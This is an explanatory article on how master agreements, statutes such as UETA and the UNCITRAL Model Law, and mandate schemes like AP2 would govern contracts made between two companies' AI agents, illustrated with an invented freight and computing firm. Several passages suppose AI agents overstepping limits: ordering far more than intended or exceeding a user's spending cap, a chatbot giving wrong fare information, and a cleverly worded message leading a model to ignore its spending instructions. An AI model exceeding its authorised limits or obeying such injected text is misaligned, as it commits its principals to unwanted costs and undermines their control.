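# Standard master agreements for transactions between autonomous AI agents

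## What a master agreement does, and why contracts between AI agents lack one

A master agreement is a contract that two parties sign once and that governs every later transaction between them, so each new deal needs only a short record of its own terms, such as price, quantity and date. Derivatives traders, securities lenders and large buyers of services have used master agreements for decades. Companies have begun to buy and sell through AI agents, software that chooses and takes actions towards a goal without a person approving each one. Lawyers have started to ask what a master agreement for these agents' deals would have to contain.

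In this invented example, Northway moves freight, Calder rents out computing power, and each sells to the other through AI agents. One night snow closes a mountain road, and Northway's agent has to re-route forty lorries. It asks Calder's agent for twelve minutes of processor time. Calder's agent quotes $1.90, Northway's agent accepts, the payment goes through and the computation starts. The exchange takes about two seconds, and nobody at either company sees it. An hour later Calder's agent books space on a Northway van for a crate of replacement drives. The companies make about a million deals like these a month, most worth a few dollars or less.

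Northway and Calder are the parties to the contract, so they can sue and be sued on it. Their AI agents are not parties, nor are they "agents" in the legal sense of a person with power to bind someone else. Four other firms are involved in the purchase. One vendor supplies Northway's agent and another supplies Calder's, a platform carries messages between the agents, and a payment provider moves the money. All four have their own contracts with Northway, Calder or both, but none would sign the master agreement.

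The two agents agreed on a price and a quantity, but not on what happens if the answer arrives an hour late, if Northway's agent orders twelve hundred minutes by mistake, or if Calder goes bankrupt while it still owes Northway for a month of deliveries. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*, a summary of research with the data firm Artemis, raises the same problem for payments, where the person who delegated the task, the platform, the model's developer and the merchant could each be held responsible when an agent buys the wrong thing.

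### Master, schedule and confirmation

The best-known master agreement comes from the International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), the trade body for the derivatives market. A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate, and two banks may have thousands of them running at once. ISDA's *Legal Guidelines for Smart Derivatives Contracts* (2019) describes the three kinds of document that govern these contracts. The master agreement is a pre-printed form that the parties do not edit. In an accompanying schedule, they choose among the form's options, change clauses and add their own. Each trade then gets a confirmation that states its economic terms, usually using definitions from booklets that ISDA maintains for each kind of trade.

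If the layers conflict, the confirmation prevails over the schedule and the schedule over the master. Northway and Calder could not copy that rule unchanged, because if software writes the confirmations, an agent could change the liability clause through a field meant for delivery notes. The obvious fix is to let the confirmation prevail only on a closed list of items, such as price, quantity, date and place.

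The master, the schedule and all the confirmations form one contract, which ISDA calls the single agreement. However many trades the parties make, they have one legal relationship, and each has one financial exposure to the other. So if one party fails, the other should be able to end every trade at once. The parties can also net their debts, which means paying only the difference between what each owes.

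This saves a lot of time and money when deals are many and small. If a lawyer spent one minute on each of the million monthly deals between Northway and Calder, the work would take about 16,700 hours a month, or about a hundred full-time lawyers. It makes no sense to spend $20,000 negotiating liability and dispute clauses for a single $1.90 purchase, but spread over one month's deals, the same $20,000 comes to two cents per deal.

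Terms also need changing, and a company whose agents trade with three hundred other companies would not want to negotiate each change three hundred times. ISDA handles this with a protocol, a standard amendment that a company accepts by sending ISDA one letter. The amendment then changes the company's contracts with every other company that has sent the same letter.

The same guidelines warn people who automate trades that most early projects concentrated on the payments within a single transaction, which are the easiest part to put into code. Much of what can upset a deal happens outside the transaction, such as a party becoming insolvent, merging with another company, or finding that a new tax applies to its payments. The two-second exchange between Northway's agent and Calder's covers only the transaction itself.

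The word "default" causes confusion in all these documents because it has two meanings. In ISDA's form, an "event of default" is a listed failure, such as a missed payment, that lets the other party end the trades. Lawyers and programmers also use "default" for whatever applies when nobody has chosen otherwise. In many countries, for instance, sales law makes the price due on delivery if the contract doesn't set a payment date. "Gap-filling rule" is a clearer name for this second meaning, and it leaves "default" to mean a party's failure to perform, such as Northway not paying Calder's bill.

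### What already works

Engineers have built most of what the two-second exchange needs. The most widely used payment system for software buyers is x402, which the crypto exchange Coinbase introduced in May 2025. It uses a long-unused web status code, 402 "Payment Required". Suppose Northway's agent asks Calder's server for processor time. The server replies with code 402 and a price. The agent signs an authorisation for that sum and sends the request again. An intermediary called a facilitator then checks the signature, submits the payment to a blockchain and pays the network fee. Payment is nearly always in a stablecoin, a digital token pegged to the dollar.

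*Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026) lists three rival standards: one from Google for proving that a user authorised an agent's purchase, one from OpenAI and Stripe for connecting AI assistants to shops, and one from Stripe and Tempo for payments between machines.

Identity systems are also maturing. Companies can give an agent credentials, check them when it connects and withdraw them afterwards. According to Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) in *Law at the Speed of AI*, these tools can establish that an agent exists and has technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly gave it authority. For example, Northway's security software may allow its agent to contact Calder, an approved supplier, but the agent can still place an order there above its spending limit. Public registries do little to fill the gap. Hodge notes that people who list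 an agent on a blockchain registry declare its ownership themselves, that nobody verifies the claim, and that most participants do not bother to make one.

The American Arbitration Association and the technology company Integra Ledger have launched the Legal Context Protocol, a system for finding the terms that apply to a deal. But someone still has to write those terms.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, sorts deployments by how much governance the agents share. One organisation may control every agent, several organisations may deploy agents under agreed rules, or agents may meet on public infrastructure with no central authority. With only payment and identity systems, Northway and Calder are close to the third case. A master agreement would give them the agreed rules of the second.

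### How much trade there is

Anyone can count x402 payments because they settle on public blockchains, but purchases that an agent charges to a company account leave no public record. Grigera Naón (2026), in *AI agents are on a shopping spree*, reported that the analytics firm Chainalysis had counted more than 138 million x402 payments on the blockchain Base by the third quarter of 2026, compared with about 1,500 in mid-2025. More than 87% were for less than ten cents.

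Most of these payments are probably not trade between independent companies. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, examined 136.7 million x402 payments on Base, worth $44.1 million, over 280 days to June 2026. Because the facilitator pays the network fee, a company can pay itself millions of times for almost nothing. Reproducing all these payments would cost about $355,583 in fees. To see whether the money ever left wallets linked to the payer, Ling and colleagues traced who had funded each wallet and where the receipts went. They classed 21% of the payments as fictitious because one wallet was on both sides or the money went round a closed loop. Another 64% stayed within a group of linked wallets. By value, genuine demand was small, somewhere between $187,861, the amount that demonstrably reached a service they could name, and $20.3 million, the amount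 they could not show to be manufactured.

Hodge, writing for the blockchain analysts TRM Labs, tried to work out how many of the payers were AI agents, since ordinary scripts leave the same record. Hodge started with $52.7 million in 198.9 million payments on three blockchains since May 2025, then removed self-payments, bulk flows and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.6 million. Hodge judged that 0.6% to 7.5% of this, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million over sixteen months, looked like the work of agents. Hodge says the test may be too strict because it counts an agent as a script if it keeps paying one service the same price.

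The million monthly deals between Northway and Calder would equal about a twelfth of the average monthly traffic in Hodge's whole count. They illustrate where this trade may go, and few pairs of companies can be near that volume today. The Paypers' *AAA and Integra Ledger launch agentic commerce legal protocol* repeats a much larger figure, a forecast by the research firm Gartner that AI agents could handle 90% of purchases between businesses by 2028, worth more than $15 trillion. The blockchain counts cannot test this forecast, because most business purchasing does not use a blockchain.

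### The drafts on offer

No master agreement for deals between different companies' AI agents was in wide use by early December 2026. ConductAtlas (2026), which monitors online terms, compared Stripe, Cloudflare, Coinbase and Visa in June and found that each sets its own rules for purchases by agents, with "no standard framework", and that disputes fall under arbitration clauses designed for human users.

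The European Law Institute (ELI), working with UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, has produced the draft with the most institutional weight, *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026). Version 7, dated 28 May 2026, is the latest public text, and ELI's governing bodies have not approved it. The terms put the substance of UNCITRAL's 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting, a template for national legislation, into clauses that companies can adopt without waiting for their country to legislate. The four terms cover how each party must set up its system, which systems are eligible, whether a party may challenge a deal solely because no person reviewed it, and who bears the effects of what a system does, including outcomes that nobody expected.

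Northway and Calder could not trade on these four terms alone, because the terms do not cover late payment, netting, or which court or arbitrator decides a dispute. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner expect parties to build the terms into a wider contract. That could be a framework agreement between two companies that deal repeatedly, as Northway and Calder do, or the rules of an online platform. Every user would accept those rules on joining, and the rules would then govern the users' automated dealings with one another. A platform's rules would suit Calder better for customers it deals with only once.

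The European Law Institute (ELI) now lists March 2027 as the end date of its project *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting and Digital Assistants*. An earlier ELI page gave November 2026. The European Commission is preparing its own model terms for AI contracting but has not yet published a text. According to the Commission's *Innovative technologies and data in contracts*, an expert group began work in July 2026, and ELI is due to speak at a public webinar on the terms on 9 December.

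A standard agreement does exist for the vendor of an AI agent and the vendor's customer. GitLaw, which publishes contract templates, and the company Paid released it for free in October 2025. GitLaw's *Launching the Agentic MSA* describes an agreement that treats the agent as a tool, keeps the customer responsible for every business decision made through it, and normally caps damages at the fees paid over the previous twelve months. Northway might sign this with its vendor, but it would give Northway no rights against Calder, and it would leave Northway with most of the cost if its own agent ordered twelve hundred minutes. The European Union's model clauses for AI purchasing, described in Inside Privacy's *EU's Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses*, likewise govern the relationship between a public body and the developer of the system it buys.

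The relationship contracts that Blycha and colleagues proposed in November 2026 come closest to the full structure. A root-level contract between two enterprises would be the head agreement for all routine dealings between their agents. Further contracts would cover a particular business function or a single agent with unusual powers. The root-level contract would have to address data rights, risk allocation, recourse such as a guarantee or insurance, the events that revoke an agent's authority, audit, disputes, and what happens when an agent fails. Northway and Calder need nearly all of these terms.

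Unlike ISDA's form, these contracts depend on outside infrastructure. Blycha and colleagues want a public registry that ties each agent to a responsible company, and software that checks each action against the contract before it happens. They list the scheme's legislative basis and empirical testing among their open questions. For now the scheme is a design, but two companies could use its list of headings without the infrastructure.

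Nothing better exists, partly because the publicly visible trade creates little demand for it. An agent that pays eight cents in advance for one answer risks eight cents, and a lawyer's letter costs more than a year of such losses. This explanation is weaker when companies give each other credit, as Northway and Calder do, or when an agent can repeat a mistake ten thousand times before anyone checks.

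Who drafts the contracts also helps explain the gap. Vendors write contracts for their customers and platforms write rules for their users, and neither has much reason to draft terms for a deal between Northway and Calder. *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?*, from the American Arbitration Association (AAA-ICDR), presents a paper by the association's chief executive, Bridget McCormack, and the law professor David Hoffman. They argue that normal market evolution is unlikely to supply the missing terms, and that the organisations building this trade should write them deliberately before courts do so case by case. The association has an interest in that conclusion, since it sells dispute resolution and helped to launch the Legal Context Protocol. Still, derivatives got their standard form from an association of the firms that trade them, which had more than 900 member institutions by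 2019. A law institute, a UN commission and the European Commission are doing the drafting for AI agents, and none of them is in the business of trading through agents.

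## Who is bound when two AI agents make a contract

Nobody at Northway or Calder knew about the $1.90 purchase when their agents agreed on it. Contract law developed around people who make and accept offers, so a court would have to decide whether the agents' messages made a contract at all, and whether that contract binds Northway, the vendor that supplied Northway's agent, or no one. Statutes in most of the United States favour Calder on both points, treating the messages as a contract that binds Northway. United Nations texts support the same conclusions, but far fewer governments have adopted them.

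### The American statutes

The main American text is the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), or UETA, a model statute that state legislatures can enact. UNCITRAL tracks its enactment because the drafters borrowed from a UN model law. It lists every state except New York, plus the District of Columbia, Guam, Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands. California and Pennsylvania were the first states to enact it, in 1999, and Illinois was the most recent, in 2021.

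UETA defines an "electronic agent" as a program that someone uses to start an action or answer a message without a person reviewing it. Despite the name, this is not an agent in the legal sense. Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what they were doing or read the resulting terms. According to the official comment, the intention needed for a contract comes from the programming and use of the machine, so the programs need not have any. Northway showed its intention to buy computing when it switched on an agent whose job includes buying computing.

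Section 14 does not identify the parties, and it leaves the terms of the deal to ordinary contract law. Under Section 9, an electronic record or signature is attributable to a person if it was that person's act, and the comment counts the acts of employees and electronic agents as the person's own. In one of the drafters' illustrations, which is close to Northway's position, a company programs its computer to order goods when stocks reach a certain level, and the computer issues a purchase order in the company's name. The order is attributable to the company, just as a paper order would be.

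Calder would still have to prove that the message came from Northway's system. Section 9 of UETA allows any kind of evidence, including evidence that a security procedure worked. But the act attaches no legal presumption to such procedures, so a valid digital signature would help Calder persuade a judge, but Northway could still try to show that a hacker sent the order.

The drafters assumed that an electronic agent could act only within its preset programming, so they called it a tool and made its user responsible for the results. In their comment, they also anticipated software that acts "autonomously, and not just automatically", and left courts to interpret the definition accordingly. An AI agent that decides to buy processor time because snow has closed a road is the kind of case they left to the courts. It still fits the wording of the definition, but the reasoning behind section 14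 fits less well, because nobody at Northway programmed a rule about snow. The intention to contract has to come from Northway's use of the agent, which is easy to accept for $1.90 of computing and harder if the agent has leased a warehouse.

UETA applies only between parties that have agreed to deal electronically, though their conduct can show that they agreed. The drafters' first example is a carmaker and a supplier that sign a "Trading Partner Agreement". By 1990, lawyers had a model version of that contract for companies whose computers exchanged orders in fixed formats. A master agreement between Northway and Calder would descend from it.

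Under section 101(h) of the Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act (E-SIGN), passed in 2000, nobody can deny legal effect to a contract in interstate or foreign commerce solely because electronic agents took part in forming it, as long as their action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". E-SIGN has no rule for deciding attribution, so a court would apply section 9 of UETA in a state that has adopted it, and other state law in New York. E-SIGN therefore removes one objection to Calder's claim, but Calder still needs some other law to connect the order to Northway.

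### The international texts

The treaty on the subject is UNCITRAL's *United Nations Convention on the Use of Electronic Communications in International Contracts* (2007), which the UN General Assembly adopted in 2005. It covers contracts between parties with places of business in different countries. Under article 12, a contract between two automated systems, or between a system and a person, cannot be denied validity solely because no person reviewed each step or the resulting contract. Like section 14 of UETA, article 12 does not identify who is bound.

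UNCITRAL counts 21 parties to the Convention, including Singapore, the Philippines, Russia and Thailand. Russia applies the Convention only when the parties to the contract have agreed that it applies. China signed in 2006 but has not ratified. The United States and the member states of the European Union are not parties. Some countries that are not parties, including Australia and Viet Nam, have put some of the Convention's rules into their own law.

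Article 5 of UNCITRAL's 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting (UNCITRAL, 2025) repeats the substance of article 12 and extends it to each separate action, at any stage of a contract's life. If Calder's system names a delivery point for the crate of drives, Northway can't ignore the message merely because no person wrote it. An optional paragraph gives the same protection to contracts that a system performs, for countries where lawyers doubt that existing law does so.

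The Model Law's definition of an automated system includes systems that can give different outputs for the same input, as most AI agents do. The drafters left out the words "autonomous" and "decision" so as not to imply that a system has a will of its own. They also assumed that existing contract law could handle AI once legislators had removed some obstacles. Kern's *From Code to Consent* argues that earlier UN instruments don't adequately address AI's autonomy and that the Model Law is meant to fill this gap.

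UNCITRAL's (2026) table of countries that have adopted its texts has no column for the Model Law on Automated Contracting in the 1 September edition. There is therefore no official record of an enactment, although a country may have passed a similar law without appearing in the table. In a separate note from May, UNCITRAL (2026) set out plans to combine the Model Law with its five other texts on electronic commerce into a single package for legislators. Until a legislature enacts the Model Law, Northway and Calder can still use the European Law Institute's draft terms.

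### How article 7 works

Article 7 of the Model Law governs attribution, which is the question of whose act a system's output is. Suppose it applies to the $1.90 order, and the master agreement treats an order as Northway's if it carries a digital key from Northway's list and costs less than $500. The $1.90 order carries a listed key, so it is Northway's. Article 7 puts the agreed procedure ahead of every other test. The procedure can be in a contract between the two companies or in the rules of a platform both have joined, and it also covers messages sent before the contract existed, such as the request for a price.

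If the companies have not agreed on a procedure, the order is attributed to the person who used the system for that purpose. UNCITRAL's guide lists factors a court can consider: who deployed the system, who controlled its settings, who benefited from the action, what the contract was for, and how the parties and their trade usually behave. Northway deployed the agent, set its budget and needed the processor time to re-route its lorries. On these facts Northway is the user, even if the vendor wrote the software and runs it on its own servers. The order is attributed to Northway even though nobody there knew about it.

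It is harder to tell who is bound when an intermediary is involved. If a freight broker runs one agent for Northway and twenty other hauliers, the broker may be the user. Ordinary agency law would then determine whether the broker was acting for Northway and had power to bind it. Article 7 does not affect that law or any claim that Northway has against its vendor.

Suppose that Northway's agent orders 1,200 minutes instead of twelve, at a cost of $190. Under the third paragraph of article 7, Northway cannot deny that the order is its own solely because the result was unexpected. It may still have a defence under the law of mistake, or under the optional article 8, which can stop the other side from relying on an order it should have recognised as unexpected. Those defences affect the legal consequences of the order, which is still attributed to Northway. The fourth paragraph of article 7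 also separates attribution from liability.

The article could cause an expensive dispute over an order that has a valid key but a price of $800, above the agreed $500. UNCITRAL's guide describes the user rule as a fallback for when there is no agreed procedure, which suggests that the $800 order is not Northway's because it failed the procedure. Calder could reply that the procedure covers only orders below $500, so the user rule applies and the order is Northway's because Northway was the user. The master agreement should therefore provide that an order that fails the procedure binds nobody until a person at Northway confirms it.

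### Which rules a contract can change

Parties can change most of these rules by agreement. Section 5(d) of UETA generally permits this, with listed exceptions, and article 3 of the Convention lets parties exclude or vary any of its provisions. The Model Law has no such general clause.

| Rule | Can the parties change it? | What that means for Northway and Calder |
|---|---|---|
| UETA sections 9 and 14 | Yes | They can list the keys that bind each company, or require a person's approval above a set price |
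| UETA section 5(c), the right to refuse the next electronic deal | No | They need another channel for orders, such as email to a named person or the telephone |
| E-SIGN section 101(h) | It has no clause on the point, but it defeats only objections based solely on the use of electronic agents | They can still require a person's approval for some orders |
| Convention article 12 | Yes | They can exclude it, though they have little reason to |
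| Model Law article 5 | It has no clause on the point, but it does not override a contract term that requires a person's involvement | They can still require a person's approval for some orders |
| Model Law article 7, procedure and user | Yes, as between themselves | Their procedure does not decide a vendor's or a broker's rights |
| Model Law article 7, unexpected results | Unclear | They should put relief for strange orders in a separate clause on errors |

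Under section 5(c) of UETA, a party that has agreed to conduct a transaction electronically may refuse to do so for other transactions, and it cannot waive this right by agreement. According to the drafters' comment, Northway can't use the right to insist on paper notices for a delivery already under way, but it can make its next purchase by other means. A clause requiring both companies to use only their agents for a million purchases a month would therefore be open to challenge in 49 states. The parties also cannot change part of UETA's section 10, on errors, by agreement.

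### Whether an AI agent can be a legal agent

UETA and the Model Law both treat the AI agent as a tool. Some legal scholars would rather borrow from the law of agency, which governs people who act for others. An agent's power to commit its principal (the person it acts for) can come from express instructions or be implied by the agent's job. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* gives the example of a whiskey bar's manager who is in charge of the menu and so may order mocktail supplies for January. An agent can also have "apparent authority" if something the principal has said or done leads a third party to reasonably believe that the agent has power to make the deal.

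Deborah DeMott rejects the idea that AI agents are agents of this kind. DeMott was the sole reporter for the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the standard American summary of this law. DeMott's *When Agentic AI Met the Common Law of Agency* (2026) describes an AI agent as an "instrumentality" that a developer creates and a user deploys, and holds that it is the common-law agent of neither. Mik's *A Warning on Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the argument that agency is a continuing relationship between two persons, to which both consent. The agent must be loyal to the principal, submit to the principal's control and pay for losses it causes. Software can't consent, owes nobody loyalty and has no money.

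DeMott would still use parts of agency law by analogy. If a company presents an AI agent as able to make deals, apparent authority might give a court a reason to hold the company to those deals. Mik doubts that this adds anything, since the user of a tool is already responsible for it. Mik also points out that apparent authority depends on the other side seeing two entities, a principal and its agent, while a customer of an online shop sees only the shop. When two AI agents deal with each other, there may be nobody on either side to form a belief about authority.

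Other scholars find more use for agency law. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, combines it with the economic theory of principals and agents to analyse the problems AI agents raise. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, conclude that agency and attribution together achieve in practice what others want from legal personhood for AI. Desai and Riedl (2026) take the concerns behind agency law seriously but look to engineering for much of the remedy. They argue that online services are built so that one company's server can check the requests another's software sends, and that this design addresses several of those concerns, arguably better than the law does when it disciplines a human agent.

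Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin take a third approach in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024). They compare AI programs to agents that act for human principals but have no intentions. Where a legal rule depends on intention, people who use AI could escape it. Ayres and Balkin would therefore judge the conduct by objective standards. A court could presume that a person intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of an action, or ask whether the person took reasonable care. Their examples come largely from areas such as copyright and defamation, so applying the idea to Northway's purchase extends it. The extension is small because courts in common-law countries already interpret offers and acceptances by what a reasonable person would understand from them.

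For the ordinary $1.90 purchase, all three approaches hold Northway to the deal. They differ on the order for 1,200 minutes. Suppose Northway had told its agent never to spend more than $100 at a time, and Calder did not know about the limit. Riedl and Desai's *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) calls an agent that exceeds its user's wishes an "errant tool". Its examples include a shopping bot that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43.

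On DeMott's view, the $100 limit is a private setting on Northway's own equipment, and Calder can treat the $190 order as Northway's. Under agency law, the agent had no actual authority for the order, so Calder would need to show that Northway did something that made it look authorised, such as paying for similar orders last month. If Northway's earlier orders had all been below $20, Calder might fail. Under the objective approach, the outcome depends on whether a reasonable supplier in Calder's position would have taken the message as a genuine order, and whether Northway should have foreseen that the agent might send one like it. Calder would probably win if its other customers often buy 1,200 minutes, and might lose if none ever has.

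The approaches also differ on what Northway counts as knowing. A principal generally has notice of facts that its agent knows and that matter to the agent's work. If that rule applied to software, Northway would count as knowing everything relevant that its agent had read, including a line about night-time maintenance on page 40 of Calder's service notices. DeMott notes that this could simplify litigation, since outsiders struggle to prove what a company knew. Mik urges caution, because it is hard to establish what a neural network "knows", or even whether the word applies.

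Treating the AI agent as a tool has the best support in the statutes, and it is the easiest rule for Calder to apply when each deal takes two seconds. But it leaves Northway liable for its agent's excesses unless the law of mistake or a contract term relieves it. Agency law would protect Northway better, but it would invite a dispute about authority whenever an order looked unusual. Companies that trade a million times a month would do better to adopt the tool rule and protect themselves with express limits that both systems can check.

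### What courts have decided

The best-known ruling on a company's responsibility for its chatbot is *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a customer could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. The airline's policy, on another page of the same website, did not allow claims after travel. Air Canada refused the refund and argued in effect that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument, treated the chatbot as part of the website and ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

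Northway is unlikely to do better by arguing that its agent is a separate entity. But the case offers little guidance on contracts between AI agents, because a person was on one side and the airline lost for carelessly giving wrong information. Riedl and Desai describe the chatbot as having authorised a lower fare, but the tribunal did not hold that the chatbot had made a contract at that fare. Small-claims rulings also do not bind other courts. *Agentic AI Part II*, by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, describes responsibility for an AI agent's acts as unsettled in the United States. The firm expects courts to draw on existing law, including agency, product liability and the parties' contracts. Of these, Northway and Calder can write only the contract themselves.

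### What the master agreement has to settle

The agreement should name the legal person behind each agent. Under UETA and the Model Law, a court looks for the person who acted or who used the system, and that person can be hard to identify in a corporate group. Northway may have one subsidiary that owns the lorries, another that employs the planners and a third that pays for software. If its agent's order could belong to any of them, Calder may discover after an insolvency that its buyer was the subsidiary with no assets. A schedule that ties each digital key to one named company prevents this uncertainty.

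A master agreement needs a separate clause for stolen keys. Article 7 of the Model Law connects a system's output to the person behind it but leaves out whether a message really came from that system. Under UETA, that is a matter of proof. Northway and Calder could agree that orders placed with a stolen key bind its owner until the owner reports the theft, and that the risk then passes to the company receiving the orders. This would give Northway a reason to guard its keys and Calder a reason to block a key quickly after a report. It would also spare both companies disputes over a few dollars lost to a hacker.

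The master agreement should also define what counts as a company's knowledge. UNCITRAL considered a rule under which a system's design and the circumstances of its use could show a party's state of mind, but left the matter to judges. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal looked at the state of mind of the trading system's programmer. That approach helps little if Northway bought its agent from a vendor and the agent works out its own steps. The agreement could provide that each company is treated as knowing what the other has sent to a named address, and that anything an AI agent reads elsewhere does not count as notice.

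Finally, the companies need to choose a governing law, because the answers depend on the jurisdiction. If Calder were German, the Convention would not be part of its national law, and UETA would matter only if the contract or a court's own rules selected the law of an American state. Choosing the law of a UETA state would bring in sections 9 and 14, and the companies could write the agreed procedure and the user rule from article 7 into the contract as ordinary terms. Those terms would bind Northway and Calder, but not anyone who had not signed, such as a broker or vendor.

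## Which agents may act, and within what limits

Northway runs many AI agents. One books computing capacity from Calder, another answers customers' questions, and a third may be a trial agent that an engineer forgot to switch off. Any of them could send Calder an order, so the master agreement has to specify which agents can commit Northway and what they can commit it to.

### Defining the systems that count

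The ELI draft calls software that may act under the contract an "eligible automated system". Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner offer four ways to define one. The parties can list the systems in an annex, set technical specifications, set functional requirements, or accept any system suitable for forming or performing a contract.

A list in the annex of each agent's digital key would be easiest for Calder to check, because its server can look up the key on every order. But the companies must amend the list whenever Northway replaces an agent. With a technical specification, such as an agreed signature format, Northway can change agents freely and Calder can still test each message. A functional requirement, such as stopping at a spending limit regardless of what the agent has read, is closer to what Calder cares about, but Calder cannot tell from the orders whether the software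 meets it. Accepting any suitable system gives Calder almost no grounds to object to Northway's choice. Northway and Calder would do best to list keys and add one or two functional requirements for the software that uses them.

Northway and Calder also need to list what their agents may do. The draft defines an action to include performing a contract as well as forming one, so it covers changing a contract, ending it and giving notices. An agent that Northway listed to buy processor time could therefore try to amend the liability clause. The parties might let agents quote, order, confirm delivery and report faults, and leave amendments and termination to named people.

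The draft's first term requires each party to make its system's settings match the limits in the contract, and to warrant that it has done so. If the contract caps an order at $5,000 and Northway has set its agent to stop at $50,000, Northway is in breach before the agent buys anything. The term doesn't specify how a system must apply its limit. Northway could write "never spend more than $5,000" into a language model's instructions, but a cleverly worded message might cause the model to ignore them. Or it could put the limit in separate code that signs only orders of $5,000 or less. Both settings match the contract, so Calder should insist on the separate code.

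Under the third term, neither party may contest a deal solely because no authorised person supervised the system. A contract can't determine its own legal validity, as the draft's commentary concedes, but it can stop Northway from raising this objection. Northway keeps every other objection, including mistake. The term also covers only eligible systems, so it would not protect an order from the forgotten trial agent.

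The second term deals with that agent. Each party warrants that it uses only eligible systems, and the draft offers three consequences if a party breaks this warranty. Suppose the trial agent orders $900 of computing.

| Option | What the draft provides | Result for the $900 order |
|---|---|---|
| A | The contract does not cover the system's actions | Ordinary law decides whether the order binds Northway, without the master agreement's liability and dispute clauses |
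| B | Using the system is a breach of contract | Calder can claim for the breach, but probably needs ordinary law to hold Northway to the order itself |
| C | The user bears the legal effects and indemnifies the other party for its losses | The order binds Northway, which also covers any loss to Calder |

Option C can include a further clause that stops Northway from escaping the order on the ground that the outcome was unexpected.

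Option A is a poor fit for companies that trade constantly. It would leave some debts outside the master agreement, and a company could avoid a clause it disliked by using the wrong agent. Option C works better, but it would reward Calder for accepting an order from a key that it could see was not on the list. The master agreement should require each company to refuse orders from unlisted keys, and apply option C only when that check would not have caught the problem, for example because the engineer had connected the trial agent to a listed key.

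### Promises repeated at each deal

In ISDA's 2002 Master Agreement, which derivatives traders use, each party represents that it has the power to enter into the agreement and has taken all necessary steps to authorise it. A representation is a statement of fact on which the other side can rely. Each party is treated as repeating these representations on every date the parties enter into a transaction, so it isn't enough that they were true when the agreement was signed. A representation that proves materially wrong can be an event of default. Parties often exchange lists of authorised signatories as well.

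The ELI draft's warranties apply when a party uses a system, but the draft has no clause that repeats them at each deal. Northway and Calder could add a clause under which the sender of each order represents that the key is on the list, that nobody has revoked it and that the settings still match the contract.

Because the statements are repeated with each order, one wrong setting would produce more than 16,000 false statements in a day if Northway places half of the million monthly orders. A false statement should let Calder reject the affected order, but it should count as a default only when the total loss is material, so that Calder cannot end the whole relationship over a $3 order.

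A representation also helps only after a bad order, when Calder wants compensation. To stop the order, Calder's server needs evidence it can check within the two seconds a deal takes.

### What a counterparty can check

Fisher and McCormack (2026) write in *Identity, Trust, and the Legal Foundations of Agentic Commerce* that the useful question about an agent is whose authority it carries and within what limits. Payment companies have started to answer it with mandates, signed records of what a person has allowed an agent to do.

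Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is one such scheme. Google has donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for signing in without passwords. *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes a shopper who wants two tickets near the main stage of a concert, for no more than $1,000, as soon as they go on sale. The shopper approves these conditions on a screen controlled by ordinary code rather than a language model. The signed approval, called an "open" mandate, also contains the agent's public key and should expire as soon as the task allows.

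When tickets appear, the seller sends the agent a signed description of the purchase. The agent signs a "closed" mandate tied to that exact description and presents both mandates. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the seller must check the signatures and test the purchase against every condition it receives, using ordinary code. AP2's *Agent Authorization* adds that the seller's software must treat any condition it does not recognise as failed. The seller then returns a signed receipt, whether it accepts or refuses the purchase.

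These records are good evidence that someone approved the conditions, that the holder of the agent's key agreed to this purchase and that nobody altered it later. They do not prove that the person who approved the conditions had the power to commit a company. They also do not show why the agent bought something, so a purchase that a fraudster induced will pass if it meets the conditions. AP2 forbids an agent to present a mandate again unless the previous seller rejected it, but this rule depends on the agent obeying it, because a seller cannot tell from the mandate alone whether the agent has already used it elsewhere.

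AP2 also sends the seller the conditions on what the agent may buy but sends the budget to the firms that handle the payment, which suits card payments better than trade credit. When Calder sells on credit, no payment firm looks at the order as the agent places it, so nobody outside Northway checks the budget. AP2 lets users define new conditions, so Northway and Calder could add a maximum price to the ones Calder checks.

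Verifiable Intent, which Mastercard developed with Google, combines the FIDO Alliance's three elements in one tamper-resistant record: the consumer's verified identity, the instructions to the agent and the resulting transaction. The identity part lasts about a year, and the instructions for an agent acting alone last between 24 hours and 30 days, according to the Legal Context Protocol site. The Paypers reported that merchants can see enough to decide whether to ask for further confirmation. But the identity part connects a consumer to a payment card. If a Northway planner signed, the record would identify the planner without showing that the planner had authority to commit Northway to $12,000 of computing. The project's notes, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, explicitly make no claim of legal compliance.

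Fisher and McCormack think trust fails most often in the gap between a person's identity and their authority to act for a company. Fraudsters exploit this gap when they impersonate executives or suppliers by email, and Americans reported more than $2.9 billion in losses from such fraud in 2023.

The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) manages a worldwide system of codes that identify companies, and it already has a digital version that links a company to its officers. Its working paper *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026) proposes adding a credential for AI agents. In the paper's example, a chief financial officer authorises an agent to move money between currencies, up to a limit and for a fixed period. The agent sends its payment provider the whole chain of credentials, from the company to the officer to the agent. The provider checks each link, confirms that nobody has revoked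 the mandate and that the payment is within the limit, and then pays.

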